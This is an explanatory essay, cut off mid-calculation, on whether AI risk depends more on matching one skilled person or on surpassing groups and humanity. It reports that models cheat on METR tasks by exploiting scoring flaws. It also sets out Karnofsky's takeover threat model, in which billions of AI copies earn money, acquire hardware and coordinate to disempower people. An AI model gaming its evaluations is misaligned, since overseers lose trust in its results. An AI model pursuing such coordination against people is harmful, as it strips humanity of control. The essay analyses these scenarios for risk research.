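# Which AI capability threshold matters most for risk: matching one person or surpassing many people together

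## What does it mean for AI to surpass a person, a group or all of humanity?

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect the danger to humanity to begin, or to rise sharply, once AI reaches a certain level of ability. They disagree about the level, and much of the disagreement is about whom to compare AI with. Some have in mind the individual threshold, where one AI system matches a skilled person across most cognitive tasks. Others have in mind the collective threshold, where one AI system, or many together, outperforms a large group of people working together, up to all of humanity. The distance between the two thresholds may be very large, because companies, armies and scientific fields do things that none of their members could do alone.

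The field's best-known terms do little to clarify whom AI is being compared with. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as able as a person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more able than humans in almost every domain, but "humans" could refer to individuals or to humanity as a whole. On the first reading, the AI would far outperform any one person, including experts such as physicists and generals. On the second, it would far outperform everyone working together through laboratories, committees and other institutions.

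### Each person, or everyone together

The ambiguity predates today's AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined his machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He was comparing the machine with one man at a time, though with the cleverest man for each activity. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes his definition by calling a machine superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. This condition compares the machine with each human separately, so a machine could satisfy it and still get less done in a year than an average university.

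Whether a machine is compared with one person or with a group affects Good's most famous inference. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The inference is weaker if designing a machine takes thousands of people rather than one, because a system that outdoes the best chip designer alive does not necessarily outdo the company that employs him. Good's definition requires the machine to "far" surpass any individual, which may be enough to make up the difference, but Good did not say how far.

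The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". Neither text specifies whether "all humans" means each human individually or all humans combined.

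Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is the institute's president, gave the strong reading in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). He asked readers to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", and added that this "would certainly count". This is an example rather than a definition, so a much weaker machine might count too. The article also includes the Statement's wording and Good's, but does not address the difference between them. That difference matters to anyone who signs, because a prohibition on machines that beat each person singly would take effect much earlier than one on machines that beat everyone together. A law that borrowed the phrase would have the same ambiguity.

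Other writers use both comparisons together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a passage that *Book Review* reproduces, they fear a machine "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively", but they apply the label "artificial superintelligence" at a lower threshold, once an AI exceeds every human at almost every mental task. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, instead applied the label at the collective threshold, writing that systems that plan far better than any human who has ever lived might reach a stage called artificial superintelligence, at which they would be "smarter than humanity collectively". Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that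 he means a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and "likely every human combined". He thus treats surpassing everyone combined as a probable result of surpassing each individual, which is a contested empirical claim.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes the fair complaint that the literature uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. But the paper also changes its own standard of comparison, from "humanity" in one paragraph to "the best human brains" shortly after.

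### Scales that end at the best person

Definitions of AGI, a lower threshold, are similarly loose. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), reviews nine of them. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised it, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but did not specify which tasks or which people. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value, which includes a measure but leaves out abilities nobody pays for.

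Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with levels defined by percentiles of human performance. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The sample for each task includes only adults who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. The threshold of matching one person is roughly the "Competent" level. The top level, superintelligence, outperforms 100% of humans over a wide range of tasks.

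However, percentiles rank individuals, so they can't distinguish between systems that outperform the best one. A system slightly better than the leading expert in every field would share the top level with a system that could replace every research institute on Earth, even though the two pose very different risks.

Google DeepMind's later paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), characterises artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, so some of the same people chose a different comparison three years later. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) follows the same two steps, first defining AGI by the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level, then describing superintelligent systems that could supplant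 companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make the group comparison measurable. Testers give an AI agent and an ensemble of human experts the same families of tasks under the same constraints, including price caps. For each family they compute a margin:

m = (average AI score − average ensemble score) ÷ standard error of the difference

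The agent must lead by a set number of standard errors, for instance m = 2, in every family, and it must also show accelerating self-improvement. This is more exact than anything in the Statement, but it measures how sure the testers can be of a lead more than how large the lead is. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With m = 2, the agent needs an average lead of 0.02 on 100 tasks, but only 0.002 on 10,000 tasks. An AI could therefore be "significantly" better than a team of experts by a lead too small for anyone who hired either to notice.

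### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term common, distinguishes three ways an intellect might be superior. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals.

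Bostrom measures speed and quality superintelligence against one human mind, but he measures collective superintelligence against the best cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, which include corporations, governments and whole scientific communities. A company with 100,000 employees outperforms any individual at a huge range of tasks but still falls far short of collective superintelligence in his sense. He recognized that this standard depends on the date, remarking that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence when compared with the human groups of the Pleistocene.

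The definition makes sense if the aim is to identify something new. It is awkward as a danger threshold, because how capable a system must be to qualify depends on what the system consists of. A single fast mind qualifies if it far surpasses one person, but a network of slower minds with the same total ability might not.

The forms also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on the book, says the collective form is strongest on tasks that split into parts, and can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Speed also helps with tasks that don't split. A person who runs ten times faster finds a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The guide tentatively concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, except possibly where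 the collective benefits from having members who know different things and approach problems differently. It also notes that collectives tend to be slow. When somebody steals chewing gum from a large retailer, for example, the retailer responds at the speed of one employee, who relies on the organisation's wisdom only through procedures set months before.

A human-level mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person would do a thousand person-years of thinking in a year, without having to coordinate with colleagues. It would far surpass any individual, but humanity's 8 billion people would still have eight million times as much thinking time.

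Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could design a cleverer one. Their "indirect reach" is therefore the same, even where their direct reach differs. This may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help with placing a threshold, which concerns what a system can do when it arrives.

### Adding a clock and a headcount

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a notation that specifies both time and group size. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. His examples of t range from a second to a year.

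| Time t | Tasks on which a t-AGI would beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, writing short articles, most tasks in office jobs, such as giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
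| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | nearly everything |

The time limit applies only to the humans, and the AI can take any amount of time. Ngo also deliberately set aside how many copies of the AI run, where a copy is one running process of a trained model. He thought the principled question there was what fraction of the world's computing power the task would take. But he expected the main obstacle to be getting an AI to do a task at all, and thought that an AI that could do it would nearly always need only a negligible fraction. He chose experts for the comparison because most people have next to no experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming shows very little.

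To describe superhuman ability, Ngo added a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on tasks for time t. He writes that he typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that would outdo the whole human population working together for a year.

A t-AGI has to beat *most* experts, whereas a (t,n)-AGI has to beat *any* group of n. A (1 year, 1)-AGI therefore meets a stricter standard than a 1-year AGI, since no individual anywhere may do better, and it comes close to Good's machine. The thresholds are far enough apart that a system can match skilled people, then surpass every one of them, and still lose to a team of twenty.

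Time and people also can't be traded freely. One person working for a year and 365 people working for a day put in the same number of person-days, but the one person can become proficient in a new field and the group can't, though it could read 365 long reports. Ngo stops his table at a year because he thinks longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, nearly always break down into pieces that don't require the whole picture. One commenter objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes longer than a year and doesn't break down like that. Another pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, thanks to decades of thinking that the one second doesn't include. Ngo replied that building a test around whatever one expert happens to have studied is unfair to the machine. That is a reasonable point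 about the test, but people bring their past learning to any real contest, and a group of specialists brings a lot of it.

The top of the scale is also ambiguous, because 8 billion people have never worked together on anything. Humanity as it is actually organised, with its rivalries and duplicated effort, would be much easier to beat than an ideally coordinated humanity, and the notation covers both. The threshold also depends on what tools people have. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI should be compared with humans using the best AI tools of the day. In her example, an AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022. Morris and colleagues don't settle whether people should have such tools in their own tests, and suggest deciding task by task. If people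 are allowed the tools, the collective threshold rises every time the tools improve.

### Why the distance depends on the task

How far apart the thresholds are depends on how a group's efforts combine. The psychologist Ivan Steiner, who studied why groups often perform below their potential, classified tasks by how members' contributions produce a result. On an additive task, the contributions sum. Translating a large set of documents is additive, because twice as many translators can finish roughly twice as many pages. On a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, the group succeeds if any one member does.

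If a group's output is the sum of its members' output, an AI that works twice as fast as a person outperforms every member of a 300-person group, but the group still produces 150 times as much as the AI. Matching the group would take 150 copies. Real groups lose some output to coordination, so somewhat fewer copies may be enough if they coordinate better than the people do.

In the disjunctive case, suppose each of 300 people has a 1% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, and everybody recognises a correct answer on seeing it. The chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the group has about a 95% chance of success. An AI with a 2% chance of success on a single try is twice as likely as any one person to solve the problem, but far less likely than the group.

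| Independent tries | People, 1% each | AI, 2% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| 150 | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 99.8% |

Suppose 300 people each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and an AI has a 2% chance on each try. If all attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one person succeeds. The AI would need about 150 tries to match the group, or a success rate of about 95% to match it in one try. More generally, if a person succeeds with a small probability p and the AI with a small probability q, the AI needs about n × p/q tries to equal n people.

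Treating the tries as independent is a strong assumption here, and it is less plausible for copies of one model than for strangers. If "2%" means the model always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98, then 150 tries at one of those 98 will all fail.

Both kinds of task gave the answer 150, but the results differ as the group grows. Adding another 300 translators doubles the number of pages translated. Adding another 300 riddle-solvers raises the chance of success from 95.1% to 99.8%, after which more people barely help. If all 8 billion people tried the 1% problem, about 80 million would solve it. An AI can do no better than solve it too, so it can surpass humanity on such a problem only by being faster or cheaper.

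But if each person has zero probability of solving a problem, adding people doesn't help, whether there are 300 or 8 billion. Grace makes this point in a footnote to her argument that human power comes from societies rather than single minds. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Human society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but on that task it surpasses the best individual and all of humanity at the same time.

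The footnote assumes that each problem is solved whole by one mind. Steiner called such tasks unitary, as opposed to divisible tasks, which people can split among themselves. If a problem of difficulty 10 splits into six problems of difficulty 9, society can solve it even though no single member can. An AI that solves it alone has surpassed the best individual but only matched the group. Much of mathematics is divisible in this way over a long enough period, which is Ngo's point about Fermat.

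Recent AI work contains examples of both sorts. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities of one type in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The proof is significant because it was found at all, while the vulnerabilities are significant for their number. Enough skilled people with enough time might have produced a similar list of vulnerabilities.

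The distance between matching one person and surpassing many people together depends on the task. It can be almost nothing for a hard problem that can't be divided up, and a factor of millions for bulk work. A takeover, the literature's term for an attempt by AI systems to gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, would involve many tasks of both kinds. People who picture it as one brilliant invention will place the danger earlier than people who picture it as a war or an economy.

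### Ability and intent

All of these definitions concern ability, which is only one part of the case that AI is dangerous. Grace's essay for AI Impacts divides that case into separate claims: that advanced AI will pursue goals, that the goals will be bad, and that AI will be superior enough to overpower humanity. The thresholds belong to the last claim. They concern what AI could do if it were directed against people, not whether it would be or who would direct it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose warning CBS News reported, fears that the companies will fail to control their systems, and fears almost as much that they will succeed and leave a tiny handful of people in command of them. Both outcomes raise the same questions about what AI could do and how large a lead would be enough for world domination, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

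Intent still matters because it affects how much AI labour goes into taking power. Grace observes that only this labour is relevant, and that most AI systems might spend nearly all their time on the work people gave them. A million copies preparing tax returns would add nothing to an attack, however capable each of them was.

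## How do today's AI systems compare with individuals and with groups?

AI has helped solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not, but it still falls short of a single employee in at least one workplace. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the research institute Epoch AI had tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

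### One AI against one skilled person

Most measurements compare AI with individuals. The best known is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The model itself usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first pay people to do each task and time them. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the task's length, the curve has roughly this form:

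p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both readings from METR's data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
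|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.4, but its 80% horizon was only about 30% longer. Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons imply a b of about 0.8. With that value and a 50% horizon of 17 hours, the model would still fail at about 9% of tasks that take a person one hour, and it would succeed at about a third of 40-hour tasks.

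METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, and the length had been doubling about every seven months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate, which is almost exactly how long it took.

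The absolute task lengths are less trustworthy than the trend. METR's contractors are new to each project, so they take longer than somebody who knows it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a serious problem for judging whether a task rated at a week would really take a person a week. It matters less for ranking the models, because every model's score is based on the same people's times.

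Long tasks are also scarce. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for Mythos Preview took people 16 hours or more. And models cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with the cheating attempts left out and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success, but it endorsed none of these estimates.

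Richard Ngo defines a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together for time t. In his notation, METR's time horizon measures t and leaves n at 1. This is partly deliberate, because METR wants coherent units of work that can't be trivially divided among people. It therefore treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its original suite also has no tasks that involve cooperating or competing with other agents. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that most tasks that take people months require collaboration. So as horizons lengthen, the comparison is with an increasingly unusual person, someone who works alone for months on a self-contained problem. A one-year horizon would show that an AI could often do what a lone programmer does in a year, but it would be only indirect evidence of how the AI compares with a company of fifty people.

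Even for n = 1, the time-horizon measure is less demanding than Ngo's. A (1 week, 1)-AGI would have to beat every individual at a week's work, whereas an agent with a one-week horizon has to succeed half the time at tasks that a typical skilled contractor finishes in a week.

### Paid work

Outside software, the broadest comparison is probably GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in 48% of comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 71%.

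By that measure, AI had already matched individual professionals a year ago, which seems to conflict with Epoch's assessment of much stronger models. The most likely explanation is that GDPval tasks come with complete files and instructions, so somebody has already decided what needs doing. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the result is good.

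Using internal data, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, success rates are comparable for tasks that would take a person about a work week, more than ten times as long.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at 80% reliability. He estimates a real-world horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Some of this gap arises because the horizons are based on how long different people take, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If that difference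 accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains for the messiness of real work. Closing that remaining gap would take roughly two more doublings at METR's pace, although Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the benchmark's.

### Contests and forecasts against groups

Comparisons with groups are rarer. In an early one, in May 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a team of five top Chinese professionals at the board game Go, who discussed their moves with one another. A team can play only one move at a time, so its play is about as good as the best idea its members have and recognise. AlphaGo had to play better than that to win, which didn't require being five times as good as each player.

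The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives teams of three students one computer and five hours to write programs that pass hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals, the best of the 139 university teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 within the same time limit, and Google's solved 10. There was one problem that no university team solved, so even the pooled results of all 417 students come to 11. The teams weren't working together, though. If they had shared out the easier problems, dozens of students could have spent the whole five hours on the hard one. OpenAI's entry was also a small group, since two models generated solutions and one of them selected which to submit.

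Groups have a different advantage in forecasting, because averaging many people's estimates cancels errors they don't share. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with the median forecast of a few dozen superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026, so they may already have done so.

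### Problems that had defeated a profession

Far larger groups had failed at the two most famous problems that AI helped to solve in 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI released a solution in September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

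Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on that proof. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. AI has also helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

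This comparison is between AI and everyone who worked on the problem over 167 years, an unknown number of people. It is the closest thing so far to a contest between AI and humanity, but it was an imperfect comparison.

Claude and Levent Alpöge produced the proof together. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says he had the two of them combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided them to the right analogous one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. This is strong evidence that Claude can outdo a leading specialist at the hardest part of a proof, but weaker evidence that it would have found the promising direction alone.

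The pair could also build on the work of the mathematicians they beat. According to Alpöge, the argument descends from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier result, OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, used many things people had toyed with but never put together. If so, mathematicians already had most of the pieces for that result but lacked anyone who could hold them all in mind at once. Keating's first impression was that the full proof is quite different.

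Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long and written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement. He says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, the problem will turn out to have been within human reach, though each mathematician had only a tiny chance of solving it. AI would then have beaten mathematicians by a few months or years, on a task one of them was close to finishing.

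### Where groups are still ahead

Go moves, contest problems and proofs are all close to disjunctive tasks, where one good solution is enough, so AI may have passed groups only on tasks of this kind.

That conclusion is too narrow. Understanding AI estimates that the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written, and volume is an additive achievement, where contributions sum. However, Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, so over 99% of it was unnecessary. Finding the nearly one thousand Linux vulnerabilities mentioned earlier was also bulk work, but each finding was useful on its own.

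The successes more consistently involve answers that a person or a computer can check. Checking helps during training because AI companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can do the grading, as in maths and coding. It also helps once a model is at work, because the model can fail many times and keep the one attempt that passes the check.

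Retrying helps only on some tasks, though. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and got mixed results on the rest. A single attempt at each task would succeed about half the time. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, the agent would eventually solve the mixed third too, bringing its total to two thirds. It would still fail the remaining third, unless it could solve some of those tasks but too rarely for a success to show up in six attempts.

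A reliable score is also not enough for AI to outperform a group of people, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows. In this volunteer project, participants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised code and up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the code about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 spent on the volunteers' work would have made it about 4% faster.

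That estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, the group stayed ahead on a task where anyone can check the result by timing it. Unlike a proof, the speedrun is cumulative. Volunteers with different ideas build on one another's records, and they spend most of their hours on ideas that fail.

AI can do worse than even individuals on tasks whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of an organisation's work is similarly hard to check, such as choosing a direction or noticing that a project no longer makes sense.

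As a rough measure of what AI is worth to an organisation, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, a team of ten would give up four people to keep the agents. The answers are hypothetical, and they come from people whose employer sells the agents. Even so, they suggest that AI is worth several colleagues to a team that keeps its other members, which is far short of replacing the whole team.

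None of these comparisons includes physical work. Builders, nurses and soldiers are better at their jobs than any language model because it has no body, and a higher score at mathematics does not change that.

### Why "human level" is hard to locate

In 2023 Ngo predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, sorting tasks by how long they take people. He expected AI to beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, and the best humans to stay ahead at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. By late 2026 AI has helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but on Naam's figures it fails a fifth of the time at research tasks that take an insider 9 to 16 minutes. One commenter had warned Ngo that how soon AI can do a task depends on what a person does during that time. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new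 kind of laser sensor might both take a person a month, the commenter argued, but AI would be able to summarise the book much sooner.

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even within OpenAI's research work, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Such a system may well reach the individual threshold if the standard is matching a skilled person on most tasks, with each task counted equally, but fall far short if the standard is doing a whole job.

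A whole job is hard to complete because failures compound. In Metavert's example, twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed together only 36% of the time. Uneven ability makes this worse. If nineteen steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 25% of the time, the chance of finishing is just under 25%, and improving the nineteen further would barely raise it. In a company, a person takes over the weak step, but an AI working against people's wishes could not count on that help unless it deceived or paid someone.

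People disagree about how long the unevenness will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof is a sign that the same methods will make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI says this could be right, but also takes seriously the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For now, METR's results on judgment support the second outcome. They don't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about tasks that can be tested, and those include many ways of doing harm, such as breaking into a computer, where success is very clear.

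The unevenness also means that AI can surpass groups of people at some tasks before it matches one person at a whole job, which reverses the expected order of the two thresholds. If a system has to match people at their whole jobs to count as human-level, it reaches that threshold only when its weakest relevant ability is good enough, and by then its strongest abilities will have had years to improve. The first AI to meet that standard would already be far beyond any group of people at proving theorems, and probably at much else.

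## Could AIs no more able than a person overpower humanity by numbers?

An AI that can do a whole job, but no better than a capable person, has reached the individual threshold. A single copy is about as dangerous as one more employee. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 blog post that AI of this kind could still defeat all of humanity, because people would run many copies.

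Bostrom's older argument for worrying, in *Superintelligence*, relies on abilities far beyond any person's, which he called cognitive superpowers. An AI with them could design a better AI, break into computers all over the world, manipulate people and make vast sums of money. It could also invent weapons that would overpower any army, and plan well enough never to attempt anything that people could detect and stop. Karnofsky doesn't reject this argument, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on such abilities. If he is right, AI that reached the individual threshold could reach the collective one through copying alone.

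### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs might turn on people and asks only what would happen if they did. By "defeat" he means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He does not mean that they mislead people or subtly manipulate them. The argument has six steps:

1. AI reaches the ability of a remote worker. It has no body, but it can do anything a person could do from a computer.
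2. Training this AI costs far more than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on using it.
3. The computing power that trained the AI is therefore enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
4. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Their number could soon reach billions.
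5. The copies coordinate with one another against people.
6. A population that large, with human skills and the aim of disempowering humanity, threatens civilisation.

Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Google or Intel, and more than a hundred times the number in the US armed forces, including reserves. They would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader.

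To support the last step, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks everyone would be right to worry about them, and therefore right to worry about AIs without bodies. The comparison is fair about skills, but it leaves out that AIs would at first rely on our farms and power stations, while the people on the other planet would have their own.

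If billions of AI copies acted together against people, it would be hard to deny that they could overpower humanity. Most of the doubt is about how many copies there would be and whether they would act together.

### Counting the copies

Training takes a lot of computing because a model has to process trillions of tokens, pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as when the finished model runs, because training also involves working out how to adjust the model. The computing used to train a model could therefore produce about three times as much text as the model learned from. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, using a slightly more cautious rule, pointed out that this was already a lot of text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned from a significant fraction of the text on the internet.

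Training a model on more data increases the number of copies developers can run, but making the model bigger doesn't, because it raises the compute needed for training and for running each copy in the same proportion. The commenter therefore expected the AI population to grow very quickly for a few years and then level off as developers ran out of data, while the copies kept improving. Reinforcement learning has made that limit less certain, because a model can generate much of its own training material by attempting tasks.

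To calculate the number of copies, divide the operations that went into training by the operations one copy uses in a year:

N = C ÷ (2 × P × r × 31.5 million)

C is the number of training operations, and P is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model used to produce each token. A copy produces r tokens a second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. The 2 is there because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. N is in copy-years, meaning one copy running for one year.

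If a model has 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters and was trained with 10^26 operations, a copy producing 10 tokens a second uses 2 × 10^12 operations a second, or about 6.3 × 10^19 a year. Dividing the training operations by this yearly figure gives an N of about 1.6 million, roughly the population of Philadelphia.

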